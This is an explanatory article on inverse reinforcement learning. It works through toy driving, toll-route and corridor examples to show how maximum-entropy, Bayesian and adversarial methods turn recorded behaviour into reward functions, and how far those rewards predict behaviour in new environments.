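# Inverse reinforcement learning as a generative model of behaviour and as a source of predictive reward functions

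## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and two uses for the result

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and IRL methods assume that the recorded person, animal or program was trying to maximise its total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a lot of reward.

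The reward is easy to specify for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but most other tasks are harder. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer can reward the car for slowing to match the traffic, but must also decide how much weight to give the gaps in front and behind, and tune all of these weights by trial and error. IRL offers a way to estimate them from drivers who already merge well. Economists have studied nearly the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that a standard economic model of repeated choice and a standard form of IRL yield the same choice probabilities. The economists mostly wanted to forecast the effects of policies, while the computer scientists mostly wanted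 to train machines.

The recovered reward has two uses. The first is to complete a generative model, which is a probability distribution that gives a likelihood to every possible recording and from which a computer could draw new ones. The second is to predict actions in situations that nobody recorded, by planning with the reward again after something has changed. A single algorithm can serve both purposes, but a reward that does very well as part of a generative model can still give poor predictions once the situation changes.

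### One traveller's record

Suppose someone drives to work every morning and a phone records each drive. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, here mostly the junction the car has reached. An *action* is something the driver can do in a state, such as turning towards the bridge or towards the tunnel. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, the turn towards the bridge leads to a clear road on most days and to a queue on some. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Each recorded drive is a *demonstration*, and the driver is the *demonstrator*. States, actions, dynamics and a reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. It usually also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but a short commute can be modelled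 without one.

Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. The meaning of "best explains" varies between methods. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, they added their own preferences for small rewards and for rewards that create a wide gap between the best action and the next best. Many later methods look instead for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

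Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward. It learns the policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as the correct label. For the driver, the result might be just a table with one row per junction and a percentage for each turn. The procedure doesn't assume that the driver has a goal. Rawat and Rust compare the difference between behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning to the one in economics between "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, and "structural" models, which are meant to recover the preferences behind it.

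They illustrate the value of the structural kind with the Danish tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past data contain almost no evidence of how Danes would behave under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then used them to recalculate the market under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Nobody has observed Denmark under these taxes, so the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

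### Prediction from behaviour, and prediction beyond it

From the start, Ng and Russell hoped that rewards would both help to model human and animal learning and let engineers build agents that act well in a given domain. They called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in Jordan Alexander's introduction to the method, *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018). In the driving case, the reward is more succinct because a policy for a whole city needs an entry for every junction and destination, whereas a dislike of lost minutes can be written as one number. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that the reward is also more transferable. Even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same.

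That argument concerns the demonstrator's actual reward, but an algorithm returns an estimate, chosen because it accounts for the recorded behaviour. The argument applies to the estimate only so far as the estimate resembles the actual reward in the ways that matter in the new situation.

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more statistical approach. Its "experts" are fraudsters, and it uses maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for randomness in the policy, "to account for variability in expert behavior". The learning procedure adjusts the reward to make the actions in the data as probable as possible. On this view, a model is judged by its *fit*, which is how probable it makes demonstrations from the environment in which it learned, including ones held back from training.

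In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described IRL as a kind of behaviour modelling with "certain types of generalization properties". He explained that every learning method needs some bias that governs how it extends to new cases, and that IRL's bias is to model the agent as accomplishing a goal. On this account, IRL is primarily a way to model behaviour, and the inferred reward is useful because of how it shapes the model's predictions in new cases.

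Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, explicitly ask for a utility function (the economist's term for something much like a reward) that both explains the example behaviour and predicts behaviour in similar situations, observed or not. They note that mathematical theories of decision-making mostly prescribe what an agent should do and are poor at predicting what it will do, since real agents err and nobody knows their goals in advance. Standard statistical tools can need enormous amounts of data to learn a strategy directly, because even a simple goal can produce a very elaborate strategy.

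They tested the point about data on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose among four routes, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. Their method, which extends the idea of a hidden utility to several interacting players, came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. A direct estimate of the outcome probabilities eventually overtook it, but only after about 10,000 observations. The comparison favours the method, because the simulated drivers cared about travel time and fuel and the method had both among its inputs. It still shows that assuming a goal can greatly reduce the data needed when the assumption is roughly right. Predicting what the drivers do once the roads change, which is *transfer*, is a harder test of the utility function.

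### From a reward to a prediction

A reward function does not determine behaviour by itself. To predict a driver's route from a reward of −0.277 per minute, we also need to know how long each route takes and how the driver responds to rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the link from reward to policy the *model of behaviour*, which an IRL algorithm has to invert. One candidate is perfect optimisation, where the driver always takes the best route. Another is softmax choice, where the driver picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so a higher temperature makes the choices more random.

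The generative model therefore consists of a reward, a model of behaviour and the dynamics. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) writes this as a mapping called a planner, which takes a problem setting and parameters, such as a reward and a discount factor, and returns a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions. An inverse planner infers the parameters from observed behaviour. Predicting behaviour in a new environment then means keeping the reward and the model of behaviour, replacing the old dynamics with the new ones, and running the planner again.

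Now give the driver a record. Of 100 trips, 80 went by the bridge, which takes 20 minutes, and 20 went by the tunnel, which takes 25. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 1, the odds of bridge against tunnel equal exp(*V*<sub>bridge</sub> − *V*<sub>tunnel</sub>), where *V* is the value of each route. The observed odds are 4 to 1, so the two values must differ by ln 4, or 1.386. Here are three models that achieve this:

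- A lookup table, the product of behavioural cloning, lists 80% for the bridge and 20% for the tunnel.
- A time reward charges 0.277 per minute. The tunnel takes five minutes longer, and 5 × 0.277 comes to 1.386 (before rounding).
- A bridge-liking reward ignores time and adds 1.386 for crossing a bridge.

All three give the 100 trips exactly the same probability. Testing them on another thousand held-out trips from the same months would not distinguish them either.

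Then the bridge closes, and a new road opens that takes 22 minutes and crosses no bridge. The new road is three minutes faster than the tunnel, so under the time reward the odds in its favour are exp(3 × 0.277), or about 2.3 to 1, and the model predicts that 70% of trips will take it. Under the bridge-liking reward, the model predicts a 50–50 split because neither remaining route crosses a bridge. The lookup table has no entry for the new road, so it yields no prediction.

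Like these two rewards, any other that subtracts *a* per minute of travel and adds *b* for crossing the bridge fits the behaviour perfectly if 5*a* + *b* = 1.386. The reward halfway between the two (*a* = 0.139, *b* = 0.693) predicts that 60% of trips will use the new road. A reward with a negative *b* and a correspondingly larger *a* predicts more than 70%. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all rewards that account for the behaviour the *feasible set*, and stress that its members can lead to different policies in a new environment. Mathematicians have proved how large this set is in general. In this case, data from a single week in which roadworks slowed the bridge to 25 minutes would have narrowed it considerably, because the time reward predicts an even split that week and the bridge-liking reward predicts no change.

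Rawat and Rust give a reason to doubt that the lookup table failed because it lacked a reward. Anyone can construct a reward that fits perfectly by taking the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. For the driver, this gives −0.223 for the bridge and −1.609 for the tunnel, a difference of 1.386, which is the bridge-liking reward up to a constant that changes nothing. The bridge-liking reward therefore contains the same information as the lookup table, and its forecast is 50–50 because it has no information about the new road. If the time reward predicts better, it is because travel time is a feature that the old roads and the new one share. Hadfield-Menell's goal assumption does not determine which of the two rewards to use, since a driver who saves time and a driver who enjoys bridges are both pursuing goals.

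A logistic regression of route choice on the difference in minutes, with no constant term, would give a coefficient of 0.277 and the same 70% forecast without using IRL. For a single choice between routes of known length, that regression and the time reward are the same calculation. Leaving out the constant makes the same assumption as the time reward, that the driver has no preference for or against bridges.

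The inferred reward can give different predictions from a cloned policy when a choice has delayed consequences. Suppose that both original routes are open, but flooding beyond the bridge forces a ten-minute detour. The junction near home looks the same as before, so a cloned policy based on what the driver sees at that junction still gives the bridge 80%. Planning with the time reward accounts for the whole trip, which now takes 30 minutes by the bridge and 25 by the tunnel, and gives the bridge 20%.

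| Model | Original roads | Flood beyond the bridge | Bridge closed, new road open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 80% bridge | 80% bridge | no prediction |
| Time reward | 80% bridge | 20% bridge | 70% new road |
| Bridge-liking reward | 80% bridge | 80% bridge | 50% new road |

The flood forecast also assumes that the driver has heard about the flood. Strictly, the generative model should use the dynamics the driver believes in. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this assumption, called rational expectations, as a strong one. If the driver set off for the bridge without knowing about the flood, the time reward would look wrong even though the mistake was in the dynamics.

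### What the driver will do, should do and wants

If the time reward is correct and the bridge has closed, the driver will take the new road on about 70% of mornings and the tunnel on the rest, for an average of 22.9 minutes. Taking the new road every morning would score best by the driver's reward, at 22 minutes. A traffic planner needs the 70% figure, and would badly underestimate the load on the tunnel by assuming that everyone does what scores best. Someone designing a navigation app to save this driver time should recommend the new road every day, because recommending the tunnel on three days in ten to match the driver's predicted behaviour would make the average trip longer.

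Jarrett and colleagues borrow two terms from economics that fit this difference. *Descriptive* models capture how decisions are actually made, as with the policy that behavioural cloning produces. *Normative* models specify optimal behaviour with respect to some utility function. IRL combines the two, since it uses a normative idea, reward maximisation, to help describe what someone did. They think most work in the field relies too heavily on the normative side, assuming that demonstrators are ideal or close to it and treating the reward as a "mathematical intermediary" for mimicking them. They would rather estimate imperfections, such as biased beliefs or limited flexibility, as parameters in their own right.

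The gap between the forecast and the recommendation depends on why the driver took the tunnel on those 20 trips. One reading is that the trips were errors, each of which lost the driver five minutes. Rawat and Rust find this reading in an early Bayesian version of IRL. Economists usually prefer another, in which the driver always chooses the best route but knows things the observer does not, such as a parcel to collect near the tunnel. Under suitable assumptions about those hidden reasons, the formula for the choice probabilities is again softmax, so for a simple choice like this one the observer cannot tell from the 80–20 split whether the driver is careless or well informed. If the tunnel trips were errands, the tunnel was the better route on those mornings, and the app would give bad advice by recommending the new road every day.

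Arora and Doshi distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is to build an agent that has an expert's preferences, and the other is to predict what another agent will do. Published applications fit these two categories fairly well. Work on helicopter flight is an example of the first. Engineers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features, then trained a remotely controlled helicopter on the resulting reward. Predicting taxi routes is an example of the second.

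Some researchers are also interested in the demonstrator's preferences for their own sake. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, distinguish preference elicitation, where the goal is to know the reward, from learning a policy. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discuss IRL in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, because Stuart Russell and others have proposed it as a method for learning human values.

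Even perfect prediction of a driver's choices would not establish what the driver wants. A second driver could enjoy every minute on the road, at +0.277 each, but most often take the options they value least. This driver would also use the bridge on 80% of trips and take the new road 70% of the time. The two drivers would behave identically in any road network despite having opposite preferences. The case is contrived, and most people would dismiss the second driver at once, but they would do so because of what they already believe about people, since the trip records contain no evidence against it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that many combinations of a reward and a planner account for the same behaviour and, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), adds that a preference for simple explanations is not enough in general to identify the true one. It proposes collecting behaviour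 on tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and using that data to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. For the driver, that might mean paying for early arrival for a month and recording which roads they take.

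## How a reward function becomes a probability model of the demonstrations

The forecasts for the bridge and the tunnel assumed softmax choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the same rule in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by requiring the model to agree with the demonstrations on average and to be as uncertain as possible about everything else. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the derivation of a later version of their method, which was then the most popular form of IRL.

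### From an average to a distribution

A *trajectory* τ is one complete sequence of states and actions. The method describes it by *features*, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and *f*(τ) lists the total for each feature. The trajectory's reward is θ · *f*(τ), the sum of these totals after each is multiplied by its weight. The weights θ are unknown.

The first step is to average the feature totals over the demonstrations and require the model to have the same averages. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the demonstrator's real reward is a weighted sum of these features, a model that matches the averages also earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

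Many different distributions can have the same average, though. Suppose drivers choose among three routes that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 tolls, and that they pay 0.5 tolls per trip on average. If a share *p* of the trips uses the two-toll route, then a share 0.5 − 2*p* must use the one-toll route and 0.5 + *p* the free one. Any *p* from 0 to 0.25 gives the same average.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the candidate distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ *P*(τ) log *P*(τ), a measure of uncertainty. This distribution adds no preference beyond what the averages require. For the tolls, setting the derivative of the entropy with respect to *p* to zero gives *P*<sub>0</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> = *P*<sub>1</sub>², which means that the second toll cuts the probability by the same factor as the first. An average of 0.5 tolls requires a factor of 0.434, so the three probabilities are 0.616, 0.268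 and 0.116. Since ln 0.434 = −0.834, this is softmax choice with a reward of −0.834 per toll.

With more features, the same calculation attaches a multiplier to each average that has to match, and the result is

*P*(τ) = exp(θ · *f*(τ)) / *Z*(θ),

where *Z*(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · *f*) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by *e*. The weights enter the derivation only as multipliers that enforce the match. Gleave and Toyer write that they are "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting them as a reward, because the equations for the probabilities closely resemble the standard ones for planning.

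Maximum likelihood gives the same weights. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θ · *f̃* − log *Z*(θ), where *f̃* is the average feature vector of the demonstrations, and its gradient is *f̃* minus the model's expected features. In the toll example, with a starting weight of zero, the model's expected number of tolls is 1 per trip. The drivers paid an average of 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5. Adding the full gradient to the weight gives −0.5, which lowers the expected number to 0.68 and makes the next step −0.18. The steps shrink until the weight settles at −0.834, where the expected number is 0.5 and the gradient is zero.

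A real road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each road. Because the backward pass is a form of planning with the current reward, each improvement in fit involves solving a planning problem. The same algorithm therefore produces both a likelihood for the demonstrations and a reward function to plan with.

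The likelihood version also works with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument from matched averages then no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

### When actions have random results

All of this assumes that each action has one certain result. For random dynamics, the 2008 method multiplies the exponential by the probability of each transition in the trajectory, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail, using an example where an agent can either take a sure path to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100.

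Ignoring discounting, the approximation gives the sure path a weight of *e*, the lucky shortcut a weight of *e*/2 and the unlucky one a weight of almost zero. The model therefore predicts that a third of agents will try a shortcut whose average reward is −49.5, and that nearly all of them will be lucky, as if agents could choose the random outcome.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by changing what the method maximises. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty about each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. It leaves out uncertainty about the environment's response, which the agent doesn't control. The solution is a recursion that runs backwards from the last step:

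- *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected *V* of the next state
- *V*(*s*) = log Σ<sub>*a*</sub> exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)
- *P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))

Here *Q* is the value of an action and *V* is the value of a state. Replacing the second line with a plain maximum over actions turns the recursion into value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy. In the example, *Q* is 1 for the sure path and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the model gives the shortcut a probability of about 10<sup>−22</sup>.

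Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, trace the difference to the first line of the recursion. The older formula takes the logarithm of the average of exp *V* over next states, while the causal one takes the average of *V*. Exponentiating means that one good outcome can outweigh a terrible one. When the dynamics are deterministic, there is only one next state, so the two methods agree.

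### A distribution over rewards

Both of these methods return a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every candidate reward. Their likelihood for a record of states and actions is

*P*(record | *R*) ∝ exp(α Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*\*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>; *R*)),

where *Q*\* is the total reward expected from taking the recorded action and acting optimally ever after. The parameter α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well, and is the inverse of the softmax temperature. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, *P*(*R* | record) ∝ *P*(record | *R*) × *P*(*R*).

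The prior *P*(*R*) encodes what the researcher believes about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. A Laplacian prior, for example, suits tasks in which most states carry no reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward under that prior. They prefer the posterior mean, because when a posterior has several separate peaks, no single peak represents it well. Estimating the mean takes a lot of computation, since their sampler needs the optimal policy for each reward it tries. Gleave and Toyer note that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

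For a single choice among toll routes, with α at 1, the Bayesian and maximum-entropy likelihoods are the same. With a flat prior and 100 trips averaging 0.5 tolls, the posterior for the weight centres near −0.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. After 10,000 trips with the same average, the standard deviation falls to about 0.014, but the model still predicts that 62%, 27% and 12% of trips will use the three routes. More data of the same kind can reduce uncertainty about the reward, but not the variation in behaviour.

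The two likelihoods differ when choices come in sequence. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, where the first turn leads either to path 3 or to a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. The Bayesian likelihood compares actions, so it splits the probability evenly at each fork, giving path 3 a probability of 1/2 and paths 1 and 2 a probability of 1/4 each. Maximum-entropy IRL compares whole paths and gives each a probability of 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, because under the Bayesian likelihood two equally good paths can differ in probability merely because of where the roads fork.

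Under the maximum-entropy rule, if a mapmaker recorded path 3 as two parallel lanes, its combined share would rise from a third to a half even though the path itself hadn't changed. Economists have long called this the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

### What the model explains about the variation

In one possible toll record, half of the trips use the free route and half pay one toll. In another, three-quarters are free and a quarter pay two tolls. Both records average 0.5 tolls per trip, so they produce the same fitted model.

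| | No toll | One toll | Two tolls | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half record | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fitted model | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Three-quarters record | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The model takes its mean from the data and its spread from the entropy assumption. Its variance is nearly twice that of the first record and about two-thirds that of the second. The model cannot distinguish the two records, because it assigns the same probability to every set of 100 trips that includes 50 tolls in total.

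A reward can explain variance in behaviour in the same sense as a regression, where the explained variance is the part that the inputs predict. It does this when trips have different starting points, destinations or traffic, because planning then gives a different forecast for each. The toll drivers all face the same choice, so the reward explains none of the variation among them. The model treats all of that variation as residual noise and gets the amount of noise wrong.

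A model could also "explain" the trips in the weaker sense of giving them a higher likelihood, but the reward doesn't do that either. A lookup table of the frequencies makes a record of 100 trips split half and half about a billion times more probable than the toll model does.

The entropy assumption still has a serious argument in its favour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that if a forecaster knows only the dynamics and the average features, the maximum-causal-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss (the average of minus the log of the probability given to what actually happens). The toll model's expected loss is 0.901 per trip for any true distribution with a mean of 0.5. A forecast copied from the half-and-half record could have a lower loss, 0.693, but its loss becomes infinite the first time someone pays two tolls.

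This protection is more useful when there is little data. If the toll model were true, ten trips would include no two-toll trip about 29% of the time, so a short half-and-half record is no reason to rule that route out. The chance of seeing none in 100 trips is about 4 in a million. After 100 such trips, the researcher knows much more than the mean, but the gradient is still zero, so the fit doesn't change.

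An obvious remedy is to match more than the mean. For continuous control problems, Ziebart and colleagues also match the averages of squares and products, and therefore the variances. They tested this on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The best controller for the learned cost (a reward with its sign reversed) did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. A rival method, which required a cost under which the demonstrations were optimal, did badly because no such cost existed. The test suited the entropy assumption, though, since the researchers had produced the demonstrations by adding noise to an optimal controller.

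With enough features, though, the reward becomes a lookup table, like the commuter's log-frequency reward. For three routes, adding the square of the number of tolls as a feature is enough to approximate any set of route frequencies as closely as desired.

### Noise, different goals and changing goals

The half-and-half record could come about in at least three ways:

- One driver chooses between the free route and the one-toll route at random each morning.
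- Two drivers share the car on alternate days. One never pays, and the other always takes the one-toll route.
- One driver avoided tolls for 50 trips, then got a job with an employer who covers one toll a day.

The total variance is 0.25 in all three cases, but it comes from one driver with unchanging habits choosing at random in the first, from differences between drivers in the second and from changes between periods in the third. If a driver paid one toll on the last trip, the probability that the same driver will pay one toll on the next is 50% in the first case and about 100% in the other two. The fitted model gives 27% in all three.

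Different goals call for a *latent variable*, an unrecorded label for each demonstration that indicates which of several rewards produced it. The model becomes a mixture:

*P*(τ) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> exp(θ<sub>*k*</sub> · *f*(τ)) / *Z*(θ<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of demonstrations with reward *k*. Maximum-likelihood IRL with multiple intentions, which Babeş and colleagues introduced in 2011, fits a model of this kind by alternating two steps. One step estimates, for each demonstration, the probability that each reward produced it. The other refits each reward, giving every demonstration a weight equal to that probability.

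For the three-quarters record, the algorithm might start with two groups, one with a weight of −2 per toll and three-quarters of the trips, the other with a weight of +2 and the remaining quarter. (A positive weight could represent drivers who prefer toll roads because they are quieter.) A free trip then has a 99% chance of belonging to the first group, and a two-toll trip has a 95% chance of belonging to the second. Refitting pushes the two weights further apart, and the model's frequencies for zero, one and two tolls approach 75%, 0% and 25%. A model with a single weight would give the one-toll route a probability of 27%, although nobody used it.

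A mixture can still fail if its features are too poor. When a reward depends only on the number of tolls, the one-toll route can never be the favourite, because its reward always falls between those of the other two. A driver who takes it every day averages 1 toll, so the fitted weight is zero and the model predicts an even three-way split, even though the driver never varies. Adding more groups with the same feature doesn't help. The number of groups also needs a limit, because extra groups never lower the best achievable likelihood on the training data, and in the limit every demonstration can have its own reward.

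A model of goals that change over time needs labels that can change partway through a record. Ramachandran and Amir rule out such changes by assuming that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How divide the observations into smaller groups and explain each with a much simpler reward, instead of searching for one complicated reward that explains them all. Researchers studying animals that switch goals use a sequence of labels over time.

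Demonstrations can also vary because one goal has many good solutions. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, handle this by learning one reward with many peaks. They start with a rough model of the demonstrated trajectories and train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell real demonstrations from trajectories sampled from the model. For a well-trained discriminator, the log-odds that a trajectory is real equal the log of its probability under the demonstrations divided by its probability under the model. Adding those log-odds to the current reward corrects the model, and the procedure repeats with a new discriminator. The final reward is the sum of all the corrections.

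Freymuth and colleagues also use a mixture as their policy, with a latent variable that picks one of several typical trajectories. In a path-planning test, a simulated walker took five steps and could go up or down at each one. They learned a reward using a policy with 10 components, then trained a new policy with 25 components on that reward alone. The new policy found good paths that the first had missed. With a comparison method adapted from adversarial IRL, the new policy mostly repeated the paths found in training.

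The reward evidently contained more information than the policy that helped produce it, though only on a small artificial task. The authors also argue that a reward with many peaks should remain useful when some paths are blocked, since the open paths keep their high values. This is plausible for paths that resemble demonstrated ones. But their reward estimates the log-probability of whole trajectories, so, like the log-frequency reward, it contains little information about a path unlike any in the data.

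A single reward function with many peaks and a mixture of many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations but make different predictions. If the two-toll route closes, the single reward function predicts that the drivers who used it will switch to the free route, which is the only other peak. In the mixture, those drivers have a positive weight on tolls, so it predicts that most of them will switch to the one-toll route.

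### The same model as an adversarial network

Computing *Z* in the toll model requires summing over only three routes, but a robot arm has an unlimited number of possible movements, and its exact dynamics are often unknown. *Guided cost learning*, a 2016 method, estimates *Z* from samples. It trains a policy *q* to generate trajectories, then averages exp(−*c*(τ))/*q*(τ) over them, where *c* is the learned cost function. The method alternates between using this estimate to improve the cost function and training the policy to generate low-cost trajectories while staying as random as possible. Training the policy this way brings the samples closer to the model's own distribution.

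*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that this procedure is equivalent to a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces samples, a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real, and each trains against the other. If *p* is the distribution of the real data and *q* is the generator's distribution, the best possible discriminator outputs *p*/(*p* + *q*).

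An ordinary GAN learns that ratio directly. Finn and colleagues assume that *q* is known, as it is when the generator is a policy with explicit probabilities, and put the maximum-entropy model in the place of *p*:

*D*(τ) = (exp(−*c*(τ))/*Z*) / (exp(−*c*(τ))/*Z* + *q*(τ)).

They then show that the value of *Z* that minimises the discriminator's loss is the sampling estimate from guided cost learning. With that *Z*, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy IRL objective. They also show that the generator's loss is, up to a constant, the expected cost of its trajectories minus their entropy, which is the policy's objective in guided cost learning. Training the discriminator therefore fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and the generator is a policy trained on that reward.

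They also give a reason to train adversarially even when the policy could be fitted directly by maximum likelihood. If a policy is too simple for its data, a direct fit spreads probability over all the observed behaviour and the gaps in it, as the single toll weight did when three-quarters of drivers took the free route. An adversarially trained generator tends to avoid the gaps, even if it leaves out some real behaviour. In the extreme case, it would send every driver down the free route. Each trip would look realistic, which is fine for a robot that needs one good way of doing a job, but a traffic forecast based on this generator would leave out a quarter of the drivers. The reward is still learned by maximum likelihood, so the omission affects the policy more than the reward.

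Gleave and Toyer report that, despite the equivalence, the version that evaluates whole trajectories performs poorly in practice. A successor, adversarial IRL, evaluates one state-action pair at a time. In its basic form, though, the function it learns converges to the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This function represents the policy, and recovering a reward from it takes further assumptions.

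### Matching behaviour without keeping a reward

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced a different method, GAIL, which works with a policy's *occupancy measure*. This measure records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight if there is a discount factor. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates GAIL's central result, inferring a reward and then planning with it is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, with a bonus for entropy. IRL's penalty on complicated rewards determines how closeness is measured. Someone who needs only the policy can therefore match occupancy measures without inferring a reward.

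GAIL does the matching with an ordinary discriminator, which takes a state and an action and outputs *D*, the probability that they came from a demonstration. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on a stand-in reward of −log(1 − *D*), so its reward is higher for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the demonstrator's. Because it trains in the environment, the policy can also learn to recover from its own mistakes, which are absent from a cloned policy's training data.

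This matches behaviour more closely than maximum-entropy IRL with a few features does. With a flexible discriminator and a small entropy bonus, GAIL could reproduce the half-and-half record almost exactly, including its variance. But Ho and Ermon did not want an exact match, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions in a large environment, and exact matching would keep the policy from ever trying them. GAIL also cannot distinguish the random driver from the two with fixed habits, because the two drivers' combined occupancy measure is identical to the random driver's.

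Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the stand-in reward no longer distinguishes between routes. Suppose the drivers choose with a weight of −0.834 per toll, and the policy has learned to use the three routes with the same probabilities as the drivers, 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. The best discriminator then can't tell real trips from generated ones, so it outputs 1/2 for every route, and the stand-in reward is always −log(1/2) = 0.693. A new agent trained on that reward with an entropy bonus would split its trips evenly among the routes.

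Finn and colleagues' discriminator also outputs 1/2 at this point, but only if its cost term equals the known *q* on each route, so the 0.834 per toll can still be recovered from that term. For this reason, the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not class GAIL fully as IRL.

Dai and Du point out that keeping a reusable reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem at every step of the fit. But if the road authority removes one toll from the two-toll route, the toll reward immediately predicts about 54% of trips on the free route and 23% on each of the others. GAIL would need demonstrations from drivers who had already adapted to the change.

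## Proofs about when a learned reward predicts behaviour in a new environment

The forecast for the road with one toll removed is right only if the drivers dislike tolls as such. If they avoid the two-toll route because of its traffic, removing a toll won't change their choice. To isolate this kind of ambiguity, mathematicians assume that the model of behaviour is correct and, at first, that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Even then, many rewards remain possible, and they can lead to opposite forecasts.

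### The swapped corridors

Suppose a person in a hall chooses between two corridors. The left one leads to room L, which has a reward of 1, and the right one leads to room R, which has a reward of 0. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 1, the person turns left with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.731. The probability is the same if both rooms have a reward of 0 and turning left itself has a reward of 1.

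Then a builder swaps the corridors, so that left leads to room R. The reward on rooms now predicts that the person will turn left with probability 0.269, while the reward on the action still predicts 0.731.

These are two of many such rewards. Let *a* be how much more the left turn is worth than the right turn, and *d* how much more room L is worth than room R. The log-odds of turning left are *a* + *d* in the original building, so every reward with *a* + *d* = 1 fits perfectly. After the swap the log-odds are *a* − *d*, which equals 1 − 2*d*. The forecast probability of turning left is then 50% with *d* = 0.5, 5% with *d* = 2, and 95% with *d* = −1. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 100% follows from some reward that fits the original behaviour exactly.

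### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

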